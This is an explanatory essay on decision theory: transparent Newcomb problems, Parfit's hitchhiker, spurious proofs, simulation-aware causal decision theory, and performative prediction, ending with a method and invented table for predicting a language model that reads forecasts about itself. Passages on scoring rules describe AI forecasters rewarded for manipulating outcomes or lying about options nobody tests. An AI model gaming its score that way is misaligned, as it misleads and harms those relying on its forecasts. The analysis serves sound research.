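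In the plain transparent problem with a perfect predictor, supposing that she two-boxes contradicts the full box in front of her, so she can tell that something is wrong. Here she can't tell, because the only thing that has to change is a digit she doesn't know. An onlooker who saw the full box and watched her take both could correctly infer that the digit was zero. Her act is evidence about the digit but doesn't influence it. Her policy does influence the forecast, and therefore whether the box is full, but she treats the full box as fixed. The predictor foresees her reasoning, so she finds the million only one time in ten.

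The updateless agent does the sum in the table without assuming that the box is full. The digit has the same 1 in 10 chance of being zero under both policies, and one-boxing is worth $799,100 more on average. When she sees a full box, she infers that the digit isn't zero and leaves the $1,000 behind.

EDT leads to a similar mistake in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter if and only if either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the rumour is false. But paying has no effect on the termites, and a policy of paying only loses her $1,000 whenever her house is sound. CDT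 and FDT both recommend keeping the money.

An updateless agent can still use the digit of pi in her decision. Suppose she can calculate it before she chooses, and the predictor knows this. She can then adopt the policy of two-boxing on a full box if the digit is zero and one-boxing otherwise. Under this policy, exactly one of the predictor's two statements is true whatever the digit is, so she always finds the million and averages $1,000,100.

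## What does it mean to predict behaviour in a situation that never arises?

If the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker never makes a mistake and the passenger never pays, she won't take him to town, so he will never face the choice she has to predict. Chris Leong points out in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that this makes the problem surprisingly hard to define, even though people on LessWrong largely agree that the passenger ought to pay. The glass box raises the same difficulty. A perfect predictor that follows the full-box rule never lets a committed two-boxer see the million, but the rule depends on what the two-boxer would do after seeing it.

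### Why the question seems to have no answer

To ask what a passenger who never pays would do in town, we have to suppose that he is there. A perfect driver takes only people who will pay, so he will pay, which contradicts the premise that he never pays. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, a rule known as the principle of explosion. For example, if he pays, then "he pays or 2 + 2 = 5" is true, and since he also doesn't pay, it follows that 2 + 2 = 5. The same steps would prove that he pays double, or any other claim about what he does in town.

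We can't avoid this by reading the driver's "if" as logicians usually do, so that "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose she takes the passenger if and only if the statement "if he is in town, he pays" is true. For a man who never pays, the statement is true exactly when he isn't in town. With T for "she takes him", her rule becomes

T if and only if not T.

No driver can follow this rule. If she leaves him behind, the statement is true and she should have taken him. If she takes him, it is false and she should have left him. She needs some other sense of what he "would do" in town.

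### A driver who is almost perfect

One option is to let the driver make rare mistakes. In Leong's example, someone draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver takes the passenger whether or not he would pay, and otherwise she predicts perfectly. A man who never pays therefore gets a lift 0.01% of the time. Suppose the number is 120, and she leaves him in the desert. We can imagine without contradiction that the number was 1 instead, in which case he would be in town and keeping his money.

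The change barely affects the passenger's calculation. Leong counts a loss of 1,000,000 for staying in the desert and 50 for paying. The average loss from refusing is 999,900 with this driver and 1,000,000 with a perfect one, while the loss from paying is 50 with either.

But Leong objects that agents may want to treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one, however low the error rate. A passenger might pay only drivers he believes to be infallible, because he thinks anyone who can be fooled deserves to be. If a perfect driver predicts his behaviour by asking what he would do with a fallible driver, she will predict that he won't pay, and leave him in the desert. Yet he would have paid her, because he would have believed that she was infallible.

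The objection matters little in practice, because nobody could be sure that a driver was perfect. A commenter calculated that a predictor who is right 99.31% of the time has an even chance of getting 100 independent predictions right in a row. Any real passenger should therefore allow for some chance of error. Leong accepts this, but he considers perfection a useful idealisation and wants an account that covers it.

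### Asking about the input

Leong's own answer is to ask how the passenger would respond to the information he would receive in town. Being in town may be impossible for him, but "you are in town" is only an input, and any agent does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program that always opens in the centre will never reach a position where its opponent holds the centre, but we can still load such a position and see where the program moves.

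His construction works as follows:

1. Describe the possible states of the world, with a hole where the passenger's way of deciding should go. There are three: the meeting in the desert, an ending in town after the driver predicts payment, and an ending in the desert after she predicts refusal.
2. List what the passenger would observe in each. For the ending in town, he observes the desert and then the town. The list also includes the rules of the problem, as if an oracle had told him them.
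3. Number the states, and define a fixed procedure *g* that turns a list of observations into a number. "Desert, then town" becomes 2. Because this is only a label, it exists even if no consistent world fits the passenger.
4. Let the passenger's decision algorithm *d* turn each number into an act. If he never pays, *d* turns 2 into "don't pay".
5. To make her forecast, the driver starts with a different passenger who could consistently be in town, such as one who always pays. She takes the observations *o* which that passenger would make there, and works out what the man in front of her would do with them.

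Her forecast is *d*(*g*(*o*)), which is "don't pay", so she leaves him behind. The full-box rule relies on the same kind of lookup.

If a man who never pays found himself in town, he would conclude that his situation was impossible according to his model of the world. But Leong notes that the man's model could be wrong. He might decide, for example, that the driver isn't a perfect predictor, and act on that. The driver's forecast still works, because she has to predict whatever he would do with that input, including any doubts it gives him. If those doubts led him to pay, she would take him to town, and he would have the same doubts there and pay.

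The driver needs to get the details of the input right. Suppose a passenger would pay if he arrived by day but not by night. Then "You are in town" doesn't determine whether he pays. Leong says that when several sets of observations lead to the same state of the world, the description has to include more detail. This is manageable for a short program, but a human passenger might respond to almost anything he sees on the way.

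Leong concludes that it is meaningless to ask what an agent would do in an impossible situation, but meaningful to ask what it would do with an impossible input, because all contradictory situations are logically equivalent, whereas two impossible inputs can differ. One commenter thought "meaningless" was misleading, since someone who explains what the agent would do with the input has found a way to reason about the situation it represents. That objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine Leong's method.

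After rereading Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, Leong realised that it already uses something very similar. An updateless agent's policy includes entries for inputs she could never consistently receive. The theory uses a "mathematical intuition function" to assign probabilities to different histories of the world, while Leong's *g* picks a single state, and only where a consistent one exists. He concluded that his main contribution was to examine the entries for impossible inputs, which people normally overlook.

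### When an agent proves something false about an option

A similar problem can mislead an agent who reasons about her own choices. If she is a deterministic program, every option except the one she will take is logically impossible. Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes a model by Vladimir Slepnev in which the agent knows the program for her whole universe, searches for proofs of statements such as "if I do *a*, my payoff is *u*", and aims to take the act with the best proven payoff. But if she won't do *a*, the statement is true for any *u*, in the logician's sense of "if". A *spurious counterfactual* is a provable statement of this kind that gives the wrong payoff for an act she won't take.

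Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, shows how this could cost an agent money in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). An agent can take $5 or $10. If someone gives her a valid proof that one option is best, she takes that option, and otherwise she works it out for herself. A helper program searches for a proof of this statement, X:

*If she takes the $5, she gets $5, and if she doesn't take the $5, she gets at most $5.*

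Suppose X has a proof. The helper finds it and gives it to her, so she takes the $5. That makes X true. Its first half is obviously true, and its second half is true because she takes the $5, which makes its "if" clause false. The formal system can carry out this reasoning too, so it can prove "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove X. The helper therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes $5 when she could have had $10.

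Every step is valid and X is true in the logician's sense, but it is false as a claim about what she would have got, because the other option would have paid $10. Slepnev calls this helper malicious, but warns that a badly designed proof search could do the same by accident. If the better option's payoff takes a long calculation, the ordinary proof becomes long while the spurious one stays short. An agent who looks first at the acts likely to have the shortest proofs may then find the spurious one.

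Leong later added to his post that Slepnev had noticed this danger in inconsistent situations many years earlier. A hitchhiker could make the same mistake. If he is going to pay, then "if I refuse, I will lose a million dollars" and "if I refuse, I will gain a million dollars" are both true in the logician's sense, so he can't learn from either what would happen if he refused.

A *counterpossible* is a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an idealised decision procedure needs a way to reason with counterpossibles, and they discuss attempts based on proof search and on diagrams of what depends on what. The same problem underlies Schwarz's objection to how an agent using FDT imagines alternatives.

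In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek replies that most people don't need to suppose anything impossible. If "my decision algorithm" means whichever algorithm I turn out to have, it could have given a different answer, because I could have had a different algorithm. The problem returns only for an agent who is certain which function she is, as an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be. Kocurek thinks even this agent can reason about the impossible by reinterpreting the words that describe it, though he doesn't claim to have a complete theory.

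His reply helps a passenger who is deciding what to do, because the passenger can suppose that he is a different sort of person. It doesn't help the driver, because if she imagines the man who never pays as someone with a different algorithm, she is no longer predicting what *he* would do. She still has to ask how he would respond to the input.

### A situation that arises in a simulation

If a predictor simulates the agent and shows the simulation a full box, the situation does in a sense arise, though only inside the predictor's computer. Leong uses this idea to repair his earlier proposal in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. There he argued that if the predictor is perfect, an agent who sees the million is bound to one-box, so strictly speaking it makes no sense to ask what she should do. His "erasure" approach turned this into a real decision by removing her knowledge of what was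 in the box.

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* instead weakens the condition "she sees a full box" to "she sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". Two kinds of outcome are then consistent. In the better one, she sees a full box and takes only that, for $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box and gets at most $1,000.

Leong admits that weakening this assumption is a matter of social convention, since one could equally give up the predictor's perfection. One commenter wrote a short program showing that two-boxing was consistent all along. Leong answered that the program needed more justification, because people normally state the problem as "you see a full box", which, taken literally, leaves one-boxing as the only choice. The commenter agreed that Leong was justifying an approach others already used.

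Simulation does not remove the need for prediction by input either, because the predictor still has to decide what to show the simulated agent. Leong proposes giving her the input that represents the impossible situation.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

If the simulation is detailed enough, an agent who sees a full box may wonder whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), uses this possibility to defend one-boxing in the original problem, where the box is opaque. He imagines a chooser who remembers being told off at camp for hiding candy bars. She counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this, the predictor would have to know her memories and how she uses them. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could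 predict everything else about you. He concludes that such a predictor must be running a copy of you, and that you can't tell whether you are the copy.

Radford Neal had the same idea much earlier. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he says he wrote a paper on it twenty years before, which the journal *Mind* rejected.

The possibility of being the simulation matters to a CDT agent because the simulated agent chooses before the predictor fills the box, and her choice helps to cause what the predictor does. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes this argument. The real agent's choice still has no effect on the prediction, so the argument doesn't bring in backward causation, though some readers complained that it did. The agent doesn't know whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. Neal compared this in a comment to knowing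 that you are descended from somebody famous without knowing whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

How likely is it that she is the simulation? In Dawn Drescher's two-simulation scheme, two of the three agents are simulations, so before she looks, the probability is 2/3. If she then sees a full box, she can rule out being the simulation with the empty one. Let *r* be the probability that the real box is full. On average, one simulated agent and *r* real agents see a full box, so the probability that she is simulated is

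1 / (1 + *r*).

This is again 2/3 if the real box is equally likely to be full or empty. It falls to its minimum of 1/2 if the real box is certain to be full.

The calculation gives each position a probability equal to its share of the expected number of agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call this rule Generalised Thirding in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* In their example, a predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent only on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. Generalised Thirding, which is controversial, gives the agent a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, while a rival view gives her 1/4.

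The disagreement hardly affects what she should do with the glass box. Suppose the predictor follows the full-box rule, and the real agent would take both boxes if box B were empty. If our agent is the simulation, taking only box B causes the predictor to fill the real one, which makes the real agent at least $999,000 richer. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. With probability *s* of being the simulation, one-boxing gains on average at least

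$999,000 × *s* − $1,000 × (1 − *s*),

which is positive once *s* exceeds 1 in 1,000. At 1/2 the gain is $499,000, and at 2/3 it is more than $665,000.

She can't avoid this by planning to take both boxes. A perfect predictor never shows a full box to a real agent with that plan, so if she sees one, she must be the simulation. If she then took both boxes, the real agent would find box B empty. So if she wants the real agent to be rich, CDT recommends one-boxing, whatever she expects to do.

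Under other rules, CDT may still lead her to a bad policy. The strict rule fills box B only for committed one-boxers. If an agent expects always to two-box, CDT gives her no reason to change, because it has her consider one response at a time and changing only one would not fill the box, so she gets only $1,000. If she expects always to one-box, she also has no reason to change, and she gets the million.

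Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. A policy is stable if a CDT agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. They prove that if the forecast varies smoothly with the agent's policy, she can choose beliefs about being simulated that make the best policy stable. Other policies may be stable too, and in one of their examples the worst available policy is stable. When the forecast can jump, they show that no reasonable set of such beliefs always makes the best policy stable. They count beliefs as unreasonable if they give any probability to a situation that has no chance of arising.

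### Prediction without a copy

Aaronson assumes that an accurate predictor has to simulate the whole person. A commenter called Wolfgang objected that it only has to forecast the person's choice of boxes, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the person could base the choice on any memory or feeling, so the predictor would have to foresee them all. But most people wouldn't base their choice on an arbitrary memory, and a predictor can be right about them without knowing their memories. Wolfgang added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the person knew and accepted it.

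The predictor may not need to run a simple program to know what it will do. If one line of the code reads "if box B is full, take only box B", reading that line is enough. Leong makes a similar point about people. He thinks people who say the agent might really be in the simulation are confused, because a predictor may only need to simulate the parts of her mind that make the decision, and can leave out everything else that makes her who she is.

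Neal argues that anyone who wants us to take a nearly perfect predictor seriously should at least hint at how it could work without simulation or backward causation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even if no simulation exists, the agent might identify with the prediction, because it matches her act. That would save the argument, but she would have to believe that she might be a forecast, which is much stranger than believing she might be a simulated person.

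What the agent sees also matters. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins wearing different-coloured shoes. Each twin can tell which one she is, so she has no reason to think she might be the other, and a CDT agent may go back to defecting. Similarly, if the predictor represents a full box by a single symbol in a file, an agent who sees a glass box and a pile of money has good reason to think she is real.

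If the simulated agent sees exactly what a real one would, her observation is false. She seems to see a million dollars, but there is no money in front of her, and the predictor hasn't yet decided whether to put any in the real box. An agent who thinks she may be simulated therefore can't be certain what she will get from her choice, so MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs no longer requires her to take both boxes. A two-boxer can fairly reply that this changes the problem, because the original question was what to do once you *know* that the million is there.

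The same doubt doesn't tell a CDT agent which policy to adopt in Bomb, MacAskill's case of an agent who sees a live bomb in the left box and can pay $100 to take the right one. Suppose the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb. If the agent expects to take the left box, she is almost certainly the simulation, since a real agent with that policy sees a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking the left box then protects the real agent, so she has reason to stick with her policy. If she expects to take the right box, she has an even chance of being real, which makes the left box too dangerous, so that policy is stable too.

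All this assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real one. Neal states this assumption explicitly, or else supposes that the agent always meant to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that this assumption may be where the theory fails. If a simulated agent cares only about what happens to her inside the simulation, filling the real box does her no good, and the argument for one-boxing fails.

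In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Neal limits the argument to nearly perfect predictors. He still thinks they would have to simulate people's thoughts, and he holds that CDT then recommends one-boxing. But a predictor that uses ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose could be accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. Such a predictor doesn't create a second person, and Neal thinks taking both boxes is rational in that case. The driver who reads faces is this kind of predictor. A CDT passenger who finds himself in town can be confident that he is really there, so he keeps his money.

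## Can a published forecast stay correct when the agent reacts to it?

A predictor that works from statistics will usually forecast a probability, such as a 70% chance that the agent will take only box B. If the agent reads this forecast before she chooses, her reaction may change the probability. But the predictor can publish any number between 0 and 1, and one of them may still be correct after she has read it.

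### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Let p be the announced probability that she will one-box, and let g(p) be the probability that she one-boxes after reading it. The forecast is correct if g(p) = p, which is the same test as for yes-or-no predictions.

If g is continuous, so that her probability never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, at least one forecast is correct. To prove this, let h(p) = g(p) − p. Then h(0) = g(0), which can't be negative, and h(1) = g(1) − 1, which can't be positive. Since h is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem. At that p, g(p) = p, so the forecast is correct.

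For example, suppose the agent dislikes being predicted, and g(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If the predictor announces 90%, her probability of one-boxing drops to 36%. If it announces 36%, her probability rises to 68.4%. Solving 0.9 − 0.6p = p gives p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. So if the predictor announces 56.25%, she one-boxes with exactly that probability, even though she tries to go against the forecast.

The predictor could find this number by trial and error, by announcing a forecast to many such agents, observing the actual rate, and announcing that rate as the next forecast. If the first forecast were 90%, the next ones would be 36%, 68.4%, 49.0%, 60.6% and so on, each 40% closer to 56.25% than the one before. If the agents reacted more strongly, the forecasts could swing back and forth without settling, although a correct forecast would still exist.

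The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it false (recounted in Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied elections in which voters shift toward the expected winner or the underdog.

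Suppose, for instance, that a candidate's share of the vote is 0.7 − 0.2p when a pollster publishes the forecast p. If the pollster publishes 60%, enough people rally to the opponent that the candidate gets only 58%. But a published forecast of 58.3% would be correct.

The proof depends on continuity, and some critics doubt that real reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the view that, for this reason, the result rarely applies. The objection is weaker for large groups. If a million voters each switch sides at a slightly different forecast, each switch changes the total by a millionth, and some forecast will be right to within a millionth. But the total can jump if thousands of voters react to the same headline, such as "candidate passes 50%".

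### A contrarian with a threshold

A single agent in front of a glass box may well react abruptly. Suppose a contrarian one-boxes if the announced probability of one-boxing is 50% or less, and two-boxes if it is higher. Then g(p) is 1 up to p = 0.5 and 0 above it. No forecast is correct. A forecast of 100% makes her two-box, a forecast of 0% makes her one-box, and any forecast in between is wrong because her choice is always certain.

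Now suppose she reads the forecast from a dial that she can't see clearly. When the needle is between 0.49 and 0.51, she sometimes misjudges which side of 0.5 it is on, so her probability of one-boxing falls in a straight line from 1 to 0:

g(p) = (0.51 − p) / 0.02.

Setting this equal to p gives p = 0.5. The predictor can announce 50%, and she will one-box half the time. Narrowing the blurred range doesn't change the answer, as long as the range is centred on 0.5. If she had a threshold of 0.8 and an equally blurred dial, the correct forecast would be about 79.4%.

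A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 50% chance happen half the time, events she gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, and so on. A predictor that announces 50% to 1,000 of these contrarians is calibrated, since about 500 of them will one-box, but it hasn't identified which 500. A common measure of accuracy is the squared error (y − p)², where y is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if she doesn't. Each of these forecasts has a squared error of 0.25, whatever the agent does. A forecast of 100% for a committed one-boxer is also calibrated, but its squared error is zero.

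Perdomo shows that a forecaster can be calibrated but inaccurate, even when the agent would nearly always do what a confident forecast suggests. In his example, the event's probability after a forecast of p is g(p), which equals p + 0.01 up to p = 0.5 and p − 0.01 above it. No single forecast is correct, because the probability is always one percentage point away from it. The forecaster can make the average forecast match the average outcome by tossing a coin to choose between 50% and a tiny amount more, but the average squared error is then about 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.01, because the event would go as forecast 99% of the time.

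Suppose the predictor uses the same trick on the contrarian with a sharp threshold, announcing 50% or 50.1% at random. She one-boxes whenever she reads 50% and two-boxes whenever she reads 50.1%, so she one-boxes about half the time. The forecasts look calibrated when rounded to whole percentages, but anyone who reads the decimal place can tell exactly what she will do and see that both forecasts are badly wrong. The forecasts in Perdomo's example also pass only tests that can't distinguish two nearly identical numbers.

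Perdomo's main result is that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts without knowing in advance how people will react, even if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change their reactions. The forecaster adjusts her forecasts over n trials, then picks one of the n resulting forecasting rules at random for each new forecast. With suitable methods, the calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic about whether public forecasts can match outcomes on average, though the contrarian example shows that such forecasts may still tell people very little.

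### An oracle that answers at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) adds randomness to the predictor's answers in a different way. Its "reflective oracle" is an imagined device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Someone asks it whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

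A contrarian program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If that probability were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer "yes" and the program would always output 0, a contradiction. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer "no" and the program would always output 1, also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, which the oracle achieves by answering "yes" half the time.

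The oracle never breaks its rules, because they allow either answer when the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5. The oracle's answers are about that probability, and the program can only make a forecast wrong if it is about the output of a particular run. Anyone who took "yes" to mean "it will output 1" would therefore be wrong every time.

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to explain how players can reason about each other in games such as Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both were ordinary programs that could predict each other perfectly, the second would always switch to avoid a match and the first would always switch back. With a reflective oracle, each player asks the oracle which choice is better for her. When the other player is equally likely to choose either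 side, both choices are equally good, so the oracle may answer at random, which keeps each player's chance of choosing heads at 50%. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing her strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use such an oracle to choose the act with the best effects always reach a Nash equilibrium.

Their general proof shows that a reflective oracle exists, but not how to build one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who don't know what game they are in or what strategies their opponents use. It describes strategies that come close to a Nash equilibrium and are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on them, though there may be no way to tell how close any guess is.

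### When defiance pays

Whether an agent will defy a forecast depends largely on what she gains by defying it. In the transparent Newcomb problem under the full-box rule, defiance costs her $1,000,000, so the predictor can expect few agents to defy its forecast.

The incentive is reversed in Death in Damascus, a story that Gibbard and Harper used in their essay on expected utility. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, which lists the city where a reliable predictor expects each person to be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he is in the city listed for him. In the usual version he can't read the book. Whichever city he chooses, his decision is evidence that Death will be there, so he wishes he had chosen the other.

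Now suppose the man can read the entry in Death's appointment book before he chooses a city. If the entry is "Aleppo", he stays in Damascus, and if it is "Damascus", he goes to Aleppo. Neither entry can be correct, and he survives either way. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend going to the city that the entry doesn't name, although they disagree about transparent Newcomb.

A conditional prediction solves the problem with the glass box, but it doesn't help Death. Although the predictor can know how the man would respond to each entry, Death still has to be in the same city as the man.

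Death could do better by forecasting a probability. Suppose the entry is "50% Damascus", and Death tosses a coin in secret to decide where to go. The man wants only to live, and both cities are equally dangerous, so he may as well toss a coin too. If he does, the forecast is correct, and he survives half the time, as in Matching Pennies. Unlike the contrarian with the sharp threshold, he has no fixed response to "50%".

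An unpredictable coin can help or harm an agent. If the book is closed, tossing the coin raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a related test called self-ratification, which requires an act to still look best after the agent takes into account the evidence that she will do it. Going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus both fail this test, but tossing the coin passes. If the book is open and names a city, he is certain to survive by going to the other city, so tossing a coin would only put him in danger.

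With the glass box, the value of a coin depends on how the predictor treats people who use one. Suppose the agent one-boxes on a full box with probability x and takes both boxes if box B is empty. If the predictor fills the box with probability x, her average winnings are

x × [$1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000] + (1 − x) × $1,000.

She wins $1,000,000 if x = 1 but averages only $500,750 if she tosses a fair coin. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever x is above one half, she can choose x = 0.51, always find the million, and average $1,000,490. In a footnote, Nozick has the predictor leave the box empty for coin-flippers, which removes the extra $490. Yudkowsky and Soares say that randomness in the agent weakens the connection between forecast and act without eliminating it. Both calculations are consistent with this, since x still affects whether she finds the million.

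Randomising also works only while the result stays hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a teacher who announces a surprise test for a week when the class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. She might choose the day at random so that the students can't predict it. But one time in three she will pick Friday, and the students will know by Thursday. If she rules out Friday, the students can work this out, and after Monday passes without a test, they will expect it on Wednesday.

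### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

A forecaster may have incentives too. In 2020 Perdomo and three colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, a framework for forecasts that influence what they predict. They call a forecast *stable* if no other forecast would have been more accurate about the outcomes that this one produced. They call it *optimal* if no other forecast would be more accurate when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce.

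The two can differ even in a simple case. Return to the agent with g(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. The forecast of 56.25% is stable, because it matches her actual probability. Its expected squared error is

g(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − g(p)) × p² = 0.2461.

If the forecaster announces about 54.5% instead, the agent's probability of one-boxing rises to 57.3%. The forecast is nearly three percentage points too low, but the expected squared error falls to 0.2455. The agent's choice is slightly easier to predict because 57.3% is further from 50%, and this reduces the expected error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds. A forecaster who cares only about her score will therefore announce about 54.5%.

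Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster scored by it does best by reporting what she believes. This holds only if her report doesn't influence the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when the report does influence the outcome, such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards an incorrect forecast over the only correct one. They also show that if the reaction is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonable range of possibilities, the forecast with the best score is almost never exactly correct, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome no chance.

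They also simulated how large the errors might be, using events with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The reactions were simple and linear, so this figure is weak evidence of how large a real forecaster's errors would be.

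If an event has two possible outcomes and there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, a specially designed scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as anyone likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues find that the stakes must then vary enormously. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half. No proper scoring rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes.

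Even a correct forecast can be harmful. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers react by leaving their money in or taking it out. The probability then becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. Under squared error, the 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected error, 0.09, so the score gives the system no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which a weatherman announces that a tsunami will kill people on the shore, sightseers come to watch, and some of them drown. His prediction is correct, but he has failed at his job of warning people.

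Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to improve its forecast while treating the outcomes as fixed, then repeating this with the outcomes that the new forecast produces. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a correct forecast without rewarding the forecaster for choosing among several correct ones. In the bank example, the result depends on the first forecast. A first forecast of 50% produces a probability of 47.6%, and further rounds lower it to 10%. A first forecast of 70% produces 71.8%, and further rounds raise it to 90%. This training gives the forecaster no incentive to cause a bank run, but a poor first forecast may still cause one.

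### Conditional forecasts and forecasts that nobody tests

Conditional predictions can also remove the circularity when the forecast is a probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example about Covid-19. If a forecaster puts the chance of many cases above one half, the government orders social distancing and there are few cases. If the forecast is one half or lower, the government does nothing and there are many. As with the sharp contrarian, no single probability is correct. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

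This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for someone who knows only which things influence which, a conditional forecast is guaranteed to be correct exactly when its condition separates the forecast from the outcome in this way. The full-box rule meets this requirement if the agent responds only to what she sees in box B. But if the predictor also hands her a note that reads, "If box B is full, you will take only box B," she can respond to the note itself. A contrarian who finds a full box will then take both boxes to prove the note wrong.

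A conditional forecaster may also gain by lying about the option that nobody will choose. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example whose numbers fit the hitchhiker well. A driver has room for one of two stranded passengers, and an adviser tells her how likely each is to pay. The true chances are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. If the adviser is honest, the driver takes the first passenger, and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.25. If the adviser lies and gives the first passenger a 20% chance, the driver takes the second, which halves her chance of being paid but lowers the adviser's expected squared error to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the first passenger never reaches the city, so nobody sees whether that passenger would have paid.

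Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general, and they offer two remedies. One is to score the adviser by how well the driver does, so that he has a reason to recommend the passenger more likely to pay. If the driver knows that her options always differ in value by at least some minimum amount, she can also give the adviser a small bonus for accuracy about the passenger she takes, without tempting him to recommend the wrong one. The other remedy is to estimate, from repeated cases, how much of the error was due to chance, and to penalise the adviser only for the rest. An honest adviser then has an expected penalty of zero whichever passenger the driver takes. Lying about the first passenger can't reduce that penalty, but it doesn't increase it either if that passenger stays in the desert.

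## How can an AI system be predicted if it will read the prediction?

Someone who studies a program can copy it, tell one copy that it will carry out a request and another that it will refuse, and record what each copy does. A driver who meets a passenger once in the desert can't test how he would respond to different predictions. MacDermott and colleagues think decision theory is especially relevant to AI because AI systems can be copied and inspected. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their choices, but other agents may be able to duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or its weights, the numbers it acquires in training.

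*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) implements this idea in code for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. A test environment stores a copy of the agent and runs it on inputs that the real agent may never receive. At every step, one environment computes what the agent would do if its history were the same except that every reward was zero. The result is a conditional prediction whose accuracy depends on how closely the copy matches the agent. The code relies on the copy having had the same training as the original.

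### Measuring the responses

The same method works for a language model that will read a forecast about itself:

1. Fix the exact wording of each announcement, and include the case of no announcement.
2. Run the model many times with each announcement in its input, and keep the rest of the input the same.
3. Count how often it does each thing.
4. Look for an announcement that matches what the model does after reading it.

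Suppose the question is whether a model will carry out a particular request. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Announcement in the input | Carries out the request | Refuses | Announcement comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | – |
| "You will carry out this request" | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| "You will refuse this request" | 55% | 45% | 45% |

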